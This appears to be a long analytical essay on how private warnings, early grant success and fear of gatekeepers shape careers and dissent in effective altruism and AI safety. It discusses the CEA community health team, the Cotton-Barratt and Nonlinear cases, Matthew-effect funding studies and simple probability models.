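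| What Hanna has heard | Odds | Chance of serious misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 50 | 2% |
| One warning | 5 to 50 | 9% |
| Two independent warnings | 25 to 50 | 33% |
| Three independent warnings | 125 to 50 | 71% |
| Three retellings of one report | 5 to 50 | 9% |

If three people repeat the same report, Hanna learns no more about the candidate than she would from one of them. If she mistakes them for three independent witnesses, she will think he is probably guilty when the chance is only 9%. Real cases often fall somewhere in between. If two of the three were repeating the story but had each also noticed something slightly odd themselves, and each observation multiplied the odds of guilt by 1.5, the chance would be about 18%.

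This mistake is easy to make in a field where gatekeepers often know one another. A warning can even come back to the person who started it, who may take it as confirmation. Hanna can protect herself by asking each person whether they saw the behaviour and, if not, who told them. But someone who has promised not to name their source can't say who told them, so the secrecy that protects the original witness also hides how few witnesses there are.

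A central team can sometimes trace a rumour to its source. In one of the 2021 cases, a grantmaker had heard a vague report of misconduct by someone in its field. Wise found the person who had raised the original concern and learned that it was more minor than the report suggested. With permission, she told the grantmaker what had happened, and later joined a call between the two people involved. Without her, the vague report might have counted against its subject in a later funding decision.

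### What funders and conference organisers hear

People who report a problem may worry about what the team will tell funders about them. In a May 2021 email, Wise wrote that people asked for her impressions of those they were considering funding, and that this made it hard to keep complaints made to CEA separate from what funders heard. When a reader quoted the email under her 2022 post, Wise replied that she would keep specific confidences, but that if a funder asked about someone, she would probably give a general idea of how good a fit she thought they were. She then edited the reply to say that she couldn't remember ever doing this and should develop a clearer policy.

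Wise didn't dispute the quotation, so the email seems genuine. It is good evidence that funders asked for her opinion, but it doesn't show that anyone lost a grant for complaining. One reader still thought the arrangement was unsafe, because reporting a conflict usually makes everyone involved look a little bad, including the person who reports it.

The rules are now clearer about what people reveal about themselves. The current version of the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the team won't normally use unflattering information against someone who shared it in private if the team has no other source for it. In one example, a man called Ben admits that he lied on a grant application to another organisation. The team would talk to him but do nothing else unless a colleague of his also reported the lie.

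The published rules are much less clear about what the team may tell a funder when the information came from someone else. An older version of the *Frequently Asked Questions* listed telling other EA organisations about a problem as one of the team's tasks. The current list leaves this out, but the practice may not have ended. One of the staff who take reports, Catherine Low, also advises EA Funds, which is now part of CEA. Her double role could help EA Funds avoid paying someone dangerous, but it also means that a grant applicant with a complaint might be describing it to one of the fund's advisers. The team's list of conflicts of interest covers friends, partners, housemates and major funders, but not this double role. Anyone who is worried can ask for a different staff member.

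The team doesn't decide who gets into EA Global, but it sometimes asks the admissions staff to turn away people who have caused problems. The older version said that the team "often" gave input. Conference staff can also warn or remove people who break the EA Global code of conduct.

A rejection usually has nothing to do with a complaint. Labenz (2022), in *How CEA approaches applications to our programs*, explains that CEA gets thousands of applications and can't give feedback on all of them. Staff consider how well an applicant seems to understand effective altruism, how much the applicant would benefit and what they would add socially. Labenz accepts that reasonable people could disagree about many of these decisions. One reader complained that if CEA kept its criteria private to stop applicants from gaming them, members of the movement couldn't point out problems with the criteria.

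This leaves rejected applicants guessing. When Wise described a case in which her team had advised a group about one of its former regulars, a reader joked about everyone who had recently stopped going to their local group and now feared the case was about them. Wise answered that people could ask, and that the former regular already knew about the complaints.

### Owen Cotton-Barratt

In February 2023, seven women connected to effective altruism told TIME they had experienced misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. One described flying to Britain for a job interview on a trip that an influential man had arranged. She was surprised to learn she would be staying in his home, and he made a sexual remark to her when she arrived. TIME didn't name him.

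He was Owen Cotton-Barratt, a board member of Effective Ventures UK, the charity that CEA then belonged to. He had also run a programme for young researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The remaining board members, Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues, announced in *EV UK board statement on Owen’s resignation* that he had resigned on 11 February and that they were commissioning an outside investigation. The incident had happened more than five years earlier. Cotton-Barratt's account of it differed from TIME's in scope and emphasis, but he accepted that he had made significant mistakes then and on other occasions.

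The woman had told Wise in 2021. Wise spoke to Cotton-Barratt and several of his colleagues, Cotton-Barratt apologised, and the woman wrote that she was relieved. But Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, as she told the woman at the time, and she didn't take the case to the full board. Wise eventually knew of four situations, including one she learned about from Cotton-Barratt himself. She later wrote that the others had seemed less serious individually, and that she should have paid more attention to the pattern. She also regretted not contacting the woman in the most recent case.

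The reports in this case concerned separate incidents, whereas three retellings of one report can make someone look guiltier than the evidence justifies. But Wise was the only person on the team who knew about all the reports, and her manager had only partial information.

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills led the investigation, and the boards of the British and American charities, together known as EV, published their conclusions in January 2024. They found that Cotton-Barratt had several times expressed sexual or romantic interest in younger, less influential women, which upset a number of them. Some of this happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case, he kept trying to contact a woman who had asked him to stop. Cotton-Barratt said this last finding confused him, but he called the general impression broadly accurate, said he deeply regretted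 what he had done and accepted the restrictions.

EV banned him from its events, jobs and offices for two years from the date of his resignation. If he applied to any of its projects for a grant during that time, the project had to tell the boards, who could veto the grant. He could still post on the EA Forum. The penalty was much closer to Kandori's temporary label than to a private warning, since it was public and had an end date. Unlike Kandori's label, it didn't end completely, because he would still need permission for overnight events afterwards, and each project could decide for itself whether to work with him.

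EV kept the investigators' report private to protect the women who gave evidence, so outsiders can't fully check these findings. EV advised readers to give its conclusions less weight than they would if they had seen the details. Some readers thought Cotton-Barratt had been clumsy rather than predatory. Another reader replied that praising him in the same discussion would discourage women from speaking up.

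The boards also found that the community health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. It had no clear rule on when to hand over a case involving a friend or when to tell the board. Wise apologised and described several changes. In one difficult case since then, two staff members each wrote down their questions and proposals before discussing them, which kept either from influencing the other too early. EV also began asking the team about people before appointing them to its boards.

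### Nonlinear

The Cotton-Barratt case went through a private process until a magazine article made it public. The accusations against Nonlinear came out in a forum post. Nonlinear is an incubator for projects on existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a comparable disaster. In September 2023 Ben Pace, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, published complaints from two former employees, under the names Alice and Chloe, about pay, isolation and how the founders had treated them.

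In *Sharing Information About Nonlinear*, Pace (2023) warned that much of his material came from a deliberate search for negative information. He suggested that readers imagine the worst credible things such a search would find about an organisation, then ask whether his findings were better or worse. This is sensible advice, because someone who looks hard enough can find an unhappy former employee of most organisations. A complaint found by searching should therefore change Hanna's odds less than one that reaches her unprompted.

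Becker pointed out in *Why include Drew?* that the process could have hidden bad things as well as good ones. Pace had reason to leave out stories that were hard to prove. Chloe described some of her own stories in a long comment, and wrote that before Pace's post she had never been sure who it was safe to share them with.

Nonlinear disputed at least 85 of the post's claims. In a long reply that December, it said that Pace had relied mostly on complaints from two of its 21 employees. It said these two had wanted more money and felt isolated and persecuted. It also questioned Alice's reliability, partly by saying that she had accused many other people of abuse. A published ruling by a neutral investigator is hard to find, so readers have to weigh two long, conflicting accounts.

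Probably few of them did. Spartz, one of Nonlinear's founders, asked Pace to mention the disputed claims at the top of his post because people kept missing the company's comments, and Pace added a note there. But an accusation in a popular post can reach many people who will never read a reply that appears three months later. Unlike Steve, Nonlinear could at least see what people had accused it of.

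Pace had also criticised the community health team for seldom using what it knew. Chana Messinger, then one of its managers, replied that the team didn't see pursuing justice as its mission. It rarely published its findings, partly because this took so much time, but she said it regularly used its information when advising people on decisions. People who never see the team criticise anyone in public could therefore underestimate its influence.

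### Protecting people who report and people who are accused

Wise's main argument for secrecy is that breaking it would help in one case but harm many later ones, because other people would stop reporting. A university might reveal a complainant's identity to stop a dangerous person, but Wise won't. Her concern is serious in a field where someone's harasser might also evaluate their grant application. The woman who told Wise about Cotton-Barratt in 2021 said he had arranged her trip to a job interview.

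A reader objected that courts had good reasons for giving the accused the right to hear the accusation, and that people on all sides of a conflict fear retaliation, including those who make false claims. The reader thought CEA should act on secret accusations only with great restraint, if at all.

How much evidence to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If admitting someone guilty of serious misconduct to a conference is four times as bad as turning away someone innocent, the organisers should exclude anyone whose chance of being guilty is above 20%. With Hanna's odds, one warning wouldn't be enough, but two independent ones would. If admitting a guilty person is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to 9%, and a single warning is just enough. But organisers who followed that rule would turn away ten innocent people for every guilty one.

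Excluding someone from a conference on weak evidence is easier to defend because missing one event is a fairly small loss. Losing a salary is much worse, so it would be reasonable to ask for stronger evidence before warning a funder or an employer, especially since they may already have heard the same story elsewhere. CEA partly follows this logic, since Wise usually advises against a person only for roles that involve looking after others.

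The team could improve its process for both sides without naming a witness. It could ask everyone who reports a problem whether it may share at least the type of behaviour and roughly when it happened. It could set a date to review each exclusion. A colleague who doesn't know either person could read the file and check whether several reports go back to one source.

The team would still have trouble with complaints about its own employer. In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) describes how a colleague at CEA circulated a document that included an account of her rape, which had happened outside work. She contacted the community health team, but as she understood it, CEA told the team not to get involved in a personnel matter. She made a formal complaint nine months later. Two outside reviews upheld it, and the second found that the document was sexual harassment and that CEA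 hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. CEA's chief executive, Zach Robinson, apologised publicly and accepted that CEA had made serious mistakes.

Many people still value the team. A 2023 post listed on the EA Forum's *CEA Community Health and Special Projects Team* page, whose author wrote that life would be much harder without the team, scored 257 points. If the team were abolished, people would still pass on private warnings, but nobody would have the job of checking whether they were true, and newcomers without friends in the field would be the last to hear them.

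### Has anyone used these tools against dissent?

Clear public cases of the community health team excluding someone for their opinions are hard to find. None of the 20 entries from 2021 describes a complaint about someone's views. The closest entries concern a grant that might have damaged a funder's reputation and a person who seemed to be exaggerating their expertise. The list is only moderate evidence, because Wise chose the wording and had to leave out details that could identify people. But it includes several unflattering cases, and she invited readers to ask for more information.

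Fran's experience is also mildly reassuring. She writes that CEA never tried to stop her from publishing and agreed to a settlement without a confidentiality clause, which surprised her lawyer. Her post got 683 points on a forum that CEA runs. But she had resigned by then, and she suspects that her plan to go public was one reason CEA finally took stronger action.

The line between misconduct and disagreement could still be unclear. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Contact our community liaisons*, as it stood in 2024, Low had experience advising about people who might harass others, but also about those who "could be untrustworthy, or might take unnecessary risks". Hiding a criminal record is fairly clearly untrustworthy. Risk is more a matter of opinion in AI safety, where one researcher may think that publishing a method is reckless and another that keeping it secret is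 worse. People may also disagree about the risks of a protest outside a frontier lab. A funder who hears only that someone takes unnecessary risks can't tell whether that person endangers others at events or supports an unpopular strategy.

EA Global's admissions process leaves more room than the complaints process for penalizing disagreement, because staff judge how well applicants understand effective altruism and rarely explain their decisions. They might mistake someone who rejects one of the movement's main ideas for someone who hasn't understood it. CEA could check by giving old applications, with names and decisions removed, to outside readers and asking them to mark which applicants disagreed with the movement and which had misunderstood it. If CEA had rejected informed critics more often than equally qualified supporters, that would be the first solid evidence that disagreement counted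 against applicants.

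## How early recognition compounds in small scientific fields

A small early success can follow someone for years, just as a private warning can. Suppose that when Hanna applied for her first six months' pay, an equally good researcher called Jonas applied too, and the fund could afford only one of them. The evaluators couldn't choose between them, so they picked Hanna essentially at random. A few years later she runs a nonprofit and can list several past funders, while Jonas has gone back to an ordinary software job. Part of the difference between them may come from that random choice, even though it now looks as if the fund chose well.

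### Invisible colleges and the Matthew effect

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price revived a seventeenth-century name, the "invisible college", for an informal group of researchers who know each other's work and steer a field. He thought such a group had around a hundred members. They sent each other drafts and met at the same conferences, so they learned of new results long before journals printed them.

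The sociologist Diana Crane tested the idea in *Invisible Colleges* (1972) by asking researchers in two specialities whom they worked with and learned from. One group studied how farmers take up new methods, and the other worked in a branch of algebra. In both specialities, a few very productive people had links to much of the group, and many of the others were connected mainly through them. If one of these central people notices a newcomer, the rest of the group soon hears the newcomer's name.

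Robert Merton, another sociologist, described in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) how famous scientists can get more credit than unknown ones for similar work, for example when they write a paper together or make the same discovery separately. He named this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton later recalled, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, that Nobel laureates had repeatedly made this point in interviews with the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman. He also noted that the French Academy has only 40 seats, so many talented people never got one. A funder's cut-off similarly turns a tiny difference between two applicants into a grant for one and nothing for the other.

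A simple model shows how the advantage grows. Suppose Hanna and Jonas each apply for one grant a year, and the chance of winning is 20% plus 10 percentage points for every grant already won. Hanna has already won one grant on a coin toss and Jonas has none, so their chances in the first round are 30% and 20%. After that round, Hanna has 1.3 grants on average and Jonas has 0.2. Their average chances in the second round are 33% and 22%, and the gap keeps widening in later rounds.

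| After round | Hanna's average total | Jonas's average total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.63 | 0.42 | 1.21 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2.39 | 0.93 | 1.46 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 1.22 | 1.61 |

The average gap grows by 10% each round. More generally, if each past grant adds b to the chance of winning the next one, the average gap after n rounds is (1 + b)ⁿ grants. Not counting the coin toss, Hanna wins an average of 1.83 grants in five rounds and Jonas 1.22, so she wins 50% more although neither is the better researcher. Jonas has a 33% chance of winning nothing in five rounds, compared with 17% for Hanna.

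The model doesn't account for the possibility that either applicant might give up, or that a grant might make them better at research.

### What happens to people who just miss a grant

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares people like Hanna and Jonas. The Dutch research council ranks recent PhDs who apply for an early-career grant of €250,000 and funds everyone above a cut-off. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off have nearly the same scores, so any large difference between them later probably comes from the grant.

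Of the applicants who narrowly won, 26% later won a midcareer grant worth up to €800,000, compared with 10% of those who narrowly lost. After eight years, not counting the first grant, the narrow winners had received more than twice as much from Dutch and European funders as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to have become full professors by 2018 (28% against 19%). Applicants one or two places apart elsewhere in the ranking didn't differ like this.

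The first grant didn't lead to more publications or citations, so better research probably doesn't explain the winners' later success. But the money may have given them time to write a better proposal.

Another reason for the gap is that only 40% of the narrow losers applied for the midcareer grant, compared with 59% of the narrow winners. Most of those who didn't apply had not left academia or the country. Bol and colleagues say only that the difference in application rates explains a substantial part of the gap, but their percentages allow a rough estimate. Among applicants, about 44% of narrow winners (26 ÷ 59) and 25% of narrow losers (10 ÷ 40) succeeded.

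- If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with the same 25% success rate, about 15% of them would have won a midcareer grant instead of 10%. That would have closed about 30% of the gap.
- If the winners had applied as rarely as the losers, about 18% of them would have won instead of 26%. That would have closed about half of it.

Giving up therefore explains roughly 30% to 50% of the gap. The true share could be smaller, because people who didn't apply may have had weaker ideas than those who did.

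The Dutch result is probably at the high end. Across fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, about 20% of narrow winners won a later grant, compared with 18% of narrow losers. These winners applied again more often, but their earlier grants didn't improve their review scores. If that is the usual pattern, funders could do more for Jonas by encouraging him to reapply than by hiding Hanna's past grants from reviewers. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which takes almost no effort. AI safety funders rarely explain their decisions, so someone in Jonas's position can't tell whether his application came close or had no chance.

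### How much a famous name changes a judgement

Some reviewers judge work by its author. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Nobel and novice* with a finance paper by two members of their team, the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal editor invited about 3,300 researchers to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the reviewers then received the paper with only Smith's name, only Inoua's, or neither.

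| Name on the paper | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

The reviewers can't have been trying to please Smith, because he would never learn who they were. They seem to have assumed that a laureate's paper must be good. Smith's name also made people more willing to review the paper. When the invitation named him, 38.5% of those who replied agreed, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua.

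However, reviewers who knew the paper was Inoua's when they agreed to review it were kinder to it than those who found out afterwards. Once the researchers allowed for this, his disadvantage compared with an anonymous author was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage was still large. Hiding names would therefore mainly remove famous authors' advantage. The experiment also used only one paper, and Smith had about 54,000 citations while Inoua had 42, a gap that will rarely exist between two applicants to an AI safety fund.

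A smaller rise in status had much less effect in medicine. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012), in *Matthew*, studied scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had made investigators, an honour that comes with a large research budget. They looked at articles the winners had published before the award, because the money couldn't have improved those. They paired each with an article from the same journal and year by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this award. Until the award, other researchers had cited the two articles at almost the same rate.

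Overall, the award produced only a small, brief rise in citations, and articles at least three years old gained nothing. But articles from the year just before the award gained an average of 24 extra citations over ten years, against a baseline of 68 for the matching articles. A cruder comparison, which used articles published after the award and matched only the scientists, showed a larger advantage, but more than a third of it disappeared when the researchers compared articles from the same journal. Studies that don't check the quality of the work can therefore easily exaggerate the effect of reputation.

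The boost was larger for articles on new topics, articles in less prestigious journals and articles by lesser-known winners. Readers apparently relied more on the author's status when they had less other evidence of an article's quality. Much AI safety research is on new topics, comes from people early in their careers and appears outside journals. A first grant or fellowship could therefore change opinions of Hanna more than this award changed opinions of established biologists.

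### Friends of the panel, and outsiders who stay away

Reviewers may also favour people with ties to their own colleagues. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) examines the Swedish Medical Research Council's scores for 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships. About one applicant in eight had a tie to a committee member. Wennerås and Wold report that reviewers rated these applicants' competence 0.22 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 4, than that of other applicants of the same sex with similar publications.

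An applicant without a tie would have needed roughly three extra papers in *Nature* or *Science* to make up the difference. Women faced a penalty of about the same size. The three parts of the score were multiplied together, so an extra 0.22 points for competence would raise a typical final score by about 9%, which could easily decide a close case.

The council already had a recusal rule, and the committee member with the tie did not score that applicant, so the extra points came from the other members. AI safety funders also rely on recusal for their closest ties, and it may remove less bias than they expect, especially if the remaining evaluators are friends of the recused member.

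Only about 14 of the applicants had a tie to a reviewer, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Those applicants may also have been better in ways that a list of publications doesn't show, and whether people close to a topic judge it better is a separate question. But in later data from the same council, applicants with a tie still had an advantage of about 15%, even though women now scored slightly higher than comparable men.

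A prominent scientist can also affect a field without judging anyone. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) examined the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, while still active, and compared each with similar specialities whose eminent scientist had survived.

After a star scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the speciality, while other scientists published 8.6% more, enough to offset the whole decline within five years. The newcomers' work was unusually influential, since the number of their papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. Most had published little or nothing in the speciality before, so they weren't the star's old rivals. They worked on its central questions but drew on different earlier research.

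Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they didn't want to compete with such dominant stars. Their output rose by about 13% after the death of a highly cited star and by only about 4% after the death of a less cited one. Few of the stars were in a position to block them. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals.

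Fewer outsiders also seem to have come in when the star's collaborators sat on funding panels or when the speciality was tight-knit, though these comparisons are less certain. The researchers warn against applying their results to fields organised differently from biomedicine. Still, a funder who looked only at rejected applications would miss people who had decided not to apply.

### Is AI safety an invisible college?

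AI safety had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, around ten times the size of Price's typical group. It is probably better seen as several overlapping invisible colleges, such as the people who study how models work internally and those who work on policy in Washington. Many of these groups share funders, offices and friends.

Co-authorship gives some idea of how separate AI safety is from its nearest neighbour, AI ethics, which studies present harms such as discrimination. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for safety and ethics keywords and had a language model check the results, which left 6,442 papers split almost evenly between the two subjects. Of these, 609 used keywords from both. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship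 among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

The researchers found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were between authors in the same group, safety or ethics. If specialists had chosen their co-authors without regard to group, the figure would have been about half. Chains of five or fewer co-authorships linked only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the group labels at random.

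But the 83.1% describes specialists, not everyone in the network. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties stayed within their own group. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the count leaves out anyone who had published on both subjects. Such people made up 51% of the regular authors in the network.

Few people connect the safety and ethics groups. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest routes between safety and ethics authors, and the top 5% were on 88%. Most of this concentration comes from a few people having a great many co-authors, as Crane found in her two specialities, and only a little comes from the split between safety and ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the routes.

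In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less often than the others. The team recruited mainly through a conference that brings the two communities together, so the survey may have missed the most isolated people on both sides.

The conference papers also give an incomplete picture of AI safety. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the field publishes, and their keywords probably picked up many university researchers who have never met a grantmaker from Coefficient Giving. Their network is good evidence that safety and ethics specialists seldom write together, but it can't show whether the same few people also get most of the grants.

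### Would the effect be stronger or weaker in AI safety?

Early success should count for more in AI safety for several reasons. The field has few large funders, and the biggest also advises many of the others, so one early decision can influence most of the money Jonas might apply for. Few readers can rely on peer review, so the author's name is one of the easiest signs of quality to check. Gatekeepers also decide quickly, so they can rely on an earlier grant or fellowship instead of examining an applicant more closely.

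Other features should weaken the effect. If the number of technical staff kept growing by 21% a year, it would double in less than four years, and the people who succeeded early would soon be a minority. Research topics also change quickly. Someone who won a grant in 2022 for a method that nobody uses now may know less about the latest models than a student who started last year. But a general reputation for good judgement lasts longer than expertise in one method, so changing topics probably help newcomers more with technical jobs than with grants.

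The effect of new money depends on who gets it. If it raises everyone's basic chance in the model from 20% to 40%, Hanna would win 25% more grants than Jonas over five rounds, instead of 50% more. If funders use it to back people they already know, so that the basic chance stays at 20% but each past grant adds 20 points rather than 10, Hanna would win nearly twice as many grants as Jonas.

AI safety may be closer to the second case. Philanthropic funding is likely to more than triple between 2025 and 2026, but funders that accept general applications account for only about 8% of the 2026 forecast. New open calls and the many new donors could change that.

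None of the grant studies described here looked at AI safety, so their percentages can't simply be applied to it. The Long-Term Future Fund's records would allow a comparison like the Dutch one, because the fund scored applications and used a threshold. Someone with access to the scores could follow applicants just above and just below the threshold and check who applied again anywhere in the field and who got money. About 90 people on each side would give a good chance of detecting an effect as large as the Dutch one, and the fund received 878 applications in a single year. Detecting a difference as small as that between 20% and 18% would take about 6,000 people on each side, far more than the fund's records could supply.

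## Why dissent can look costly when no grant has been refused

Scientists sometimes avoid a speciality that a star researcher dominates, even if the star never blocks anyone. People may keep quiet about a disagreement for a similar reason. Suppose Hanna concludes that a research plan popular with AI safety funders won't work. Publishing her reasons would be dissent, which here means open disagreement with views, people or organisations that gatekeepers in the field favour. Although no funder has ever threatened her or refused her a grant over her opinions, she may still decide publishing is too risky, and a rough calculation shows why.

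The numbers in this example are invented. Hanna has five possible funders or employers, each of which could pay for her next few years of work. Each has a 0.2 probability of turning her away because of the article, and would otherwise support her. She needs only one, and losing all five would cost her $300,000.

| How the patrons judge her | Chance that all five refuse | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
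| Separately | 0.2⁵ = 0.00032 | $96 |
| They share one judgement | 0.2 | $60,000 |
| Even chance of either | about 0.10 | about $30,000 |

In every row, an average of one patron turns Hanna away. Her expected loss differs because patrons who share a judgement all refuse at once, leaving her nobody else to ask. AI safety's funders probably fall between the first two rows, since they often borrow opinions from the same people but don't always agree. Each extra 10 percentage points in the chance that Hanna's patrons share a judgement adds about $6,000 to her expected loss.

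### Changing the assumptions

The $96 is unrealistically low because it was calculated as if every patron who doesn't mind the article will support Hanna, when most applications fail for ordinary reasons. If each patron had a 30% chance of supporting her before the article, roughly the Long-Term Future Fund's old approval rate, her chance of finding at least one supporter was 83%. If the patrons react to the article independently, that chance falls to 75%, an average loss of about $25,600. If they all react the same way, it falls to 67%, an average loss of about $49,900. Shared judgement now only about doubles the loss, whereas in the earlier calculation it multiplied the loss by 625. Someone with uncertain prospects has reason to worry about offending even one patron.

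Shared judgement also matters only if one patron can replace another. If Hanna needed $60,000 from each of the five, her expected loss would be $60,000 whether or not they shared a judgement. The same would be true if only one of them could afford her work. Many groups that depend on Coefficient Giving may be in that position.

The $300,000 figure depends on what other work Hanna could find. *Speak the truth, even if your voice trembles*, a January 2023 post by someone who worked on LessWrong, argues that people overestimate the danger of annoying funders. The writer, a mid-career software engineer, expected to find another job in industry easily if everyone in the field turned against them, but acknowledged that many others couldn't. If Hanna could replace most of her income within a few months and so lost only $30,000, the expected loss in the table's last row would fall to $3,000.

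The article might also help her. If it had a 10% chance of winning her $300,000 from a new supporter who admired it, the average gain would cancel the $30,000 loss. The field could also benefit far more than she does. If her argument kept funders from wasting $1 million on the plan, they should want her to publish it, but she alone would bear the risk. The LessWrong writer thought critics should speak even if it cost them money, and wanted the community to support those who suffered for it, perhaps with prizes for early criticism that turned out to be right.

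### How silence hides the evidence

Hanna has to act on her own estimate of the risk. Suppose the patrons share one judgement and the true chance that they would turn her away is 2%. The article would then cost her $6,000 on average. If she thinks the chance is 20%, she puts her expected loss at $60,000 and deletes the draft, so she never learns that her estimate was too high. Her colleagues don't learn it either, and some may take the general silence as a sign that speaking is dangerous.

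Other people's experience could correct her estimate of the risk. Suppose she considers a 2% and a 20% risk of losing support equally likely, then watches ten critics publish and keep theirs. The chance of this is 82% if the risk is 2%, and 11% if it is 20%. Her confidence in the higher figure should fall from 50% to about 12%. But the first people to speak often have the least to lose, so their safety is weaker evidence about hers. It can also be hard to tell whether anyone has suffered for speaking, because funders reject most applicants anyway and rarely explain why.

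*Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (1994), by the economist Glenn Loury, describes another way silence can sustain itself. Listeners consider both whether a statement is true and what kind of person would make it. Suppose 100 people share Hanna's doubts about the research plan. Eighty of them want the field to succeed and 20 want to discredit it. If everyone spoke, a listener could reasonably give each critic a 20% chance of being hostile. If 60 of the well-meaning critics keep quiet to avoid suspicion, half of those who still speak are hostile. That makes speaking more embarrassing for the remaining 20 well-meaning critics. If 15 of them also stop, 80% of the people still speaking are hostile. By then, 75 of the 80 well-meaning critics are silent, even though listeners estimated the odds correctly each time.

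Timur Kuran, another economist, used the term "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Hanna might go further than staying silent and praise the plan in her next grant application. Kuran also explained why apparent agreement can collapse suddenly. Suppose ten researchers doubt the plan. The first will say so alone, the second will speak once one other person has, the third once two have, and so on. All ten end up speaking. If the second researcher were slightly more cautious and waited for two others, the first would speak and nobody would follow. Both groups have the same private doubts, but an outsider would think the second group almost unanimously supported the plan.

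Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a view but think that most of the others accept it. In 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students were less comfortable with campus drinking habits than they believed the average student was. Correcting such a mistake can change behaviour. In 2020, Leonardo Bursztyn and two colleagues published a study of married men in Saudi Arabia, most of whom supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. The researchers told a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Of these, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest.

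Neither study measured fear of funders, and pluralistic ignorance would explain silence in AI safety only if private doubts were common there. There are hints that some doubts are common. In January 2023, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published a long critique of the movement. They said each of them had reached most of the critique's points alone before learning that others agreed. But they chose one another as co-authors, so their agreement doesn't show how many people in the field share their views.

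### Losses that no funder controls

Even if a funder promises not to punish Hanna, her friends may stop inviting her to dinner. If she lives in a group house with two people who work on the plan she criticises, she may have to move out. If her partner works for one of the organisations involved, a manager there could become a little less keen to renew his contract. A 5% chance that he loses $100,000 in pay would add $5,000 to the expected cost of the article.

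A mentor who feels betrayed can hurt Hanna without refusing her anything, just by sounding less enthusiastic the next time an employer calls. Hanna may also worry about losing invitations to conferences, or about donors who own shares in a lab she has criticised.

People don't have to plan any of this. In the discussion of *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, a February 2023 post about throwaway accounts on the EA Forum, one commenter said that an anonymous writer had offended him. He suspected that if he learned the writer's name and later had to judge them for a job, he couldn't assess them as he would other candidates, even though he knew that his reading of what they had written was uncharitable. He was self-employed, so he may never have to make such a decision, but many people who do probably react the same way and are less frank about it.

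Some losses fall on people who didn't write the criticism. Suppose Hanna works at an institute whose director thinks there is a 2% chance that her article will cost it a $3 million grant. The expected loss is $60,000, the same as Hanna's own in the second row of the table. The director might therefore ask her to drop the article even if no funder has expressed a view. Hanna would reasonably take this as evidence that funders punish criticism.

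### Who says they are afraid?

Most of the evidence on how people in the field perceive these risks comes from personal accounts. One is a 2023 EA Forum discussion about which groups were uncomfortable criticising which others. Its author, who ran an organisation and had done some funding work, knew many of the funders personally and still found them intimidating. There were few funders and their opinions seemed highly correlated, so upsetting one could feel like "a lifetime ban" from most senior jobs. The author had also seen little public evaluation of organisations concerned with the long-term future, and thought this was partly because the people who could evaluate them were their social peers.

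Funders were also uncomfortable criticising organisations. They rarely did so in public, because it would look like bullying. They mostly declined to fund them instead, so others learned very little. The author ran some quick polls on Twitter but called them very biased, since only the author's followers were likely to see them.

Gaensbauer (2022) made an earlier complaint in *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism*. He asked a friend to imagine telling an organisation that 60% of its work couldn't be better, that 20% needed small changes, and that the reasons for the other 20% were unclear. The friend, who like Gaensbauer had spent a decade in the movement, thought someone might get away with saying this, "but it would be hard". Several readers had never seen anything like the fear he described. One had watched a group present substantial criticism to an organisation, which responded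 respectfully and made substantial reforms. Another thought critics mostly gained respect, and wanted survey data before anyone drew conclusions from a few anecdotes. A third had met apathy far more often than hostility.

That request for data still seems right. It is hard to find a survey that asks a representative sample of AI safety workers whether and why they hold back criticism. General questions about trust or satisfaction wouldn't be enough, because someone can feel free to criticize a funder they distrust, or be afraid of upsetting one they admire.

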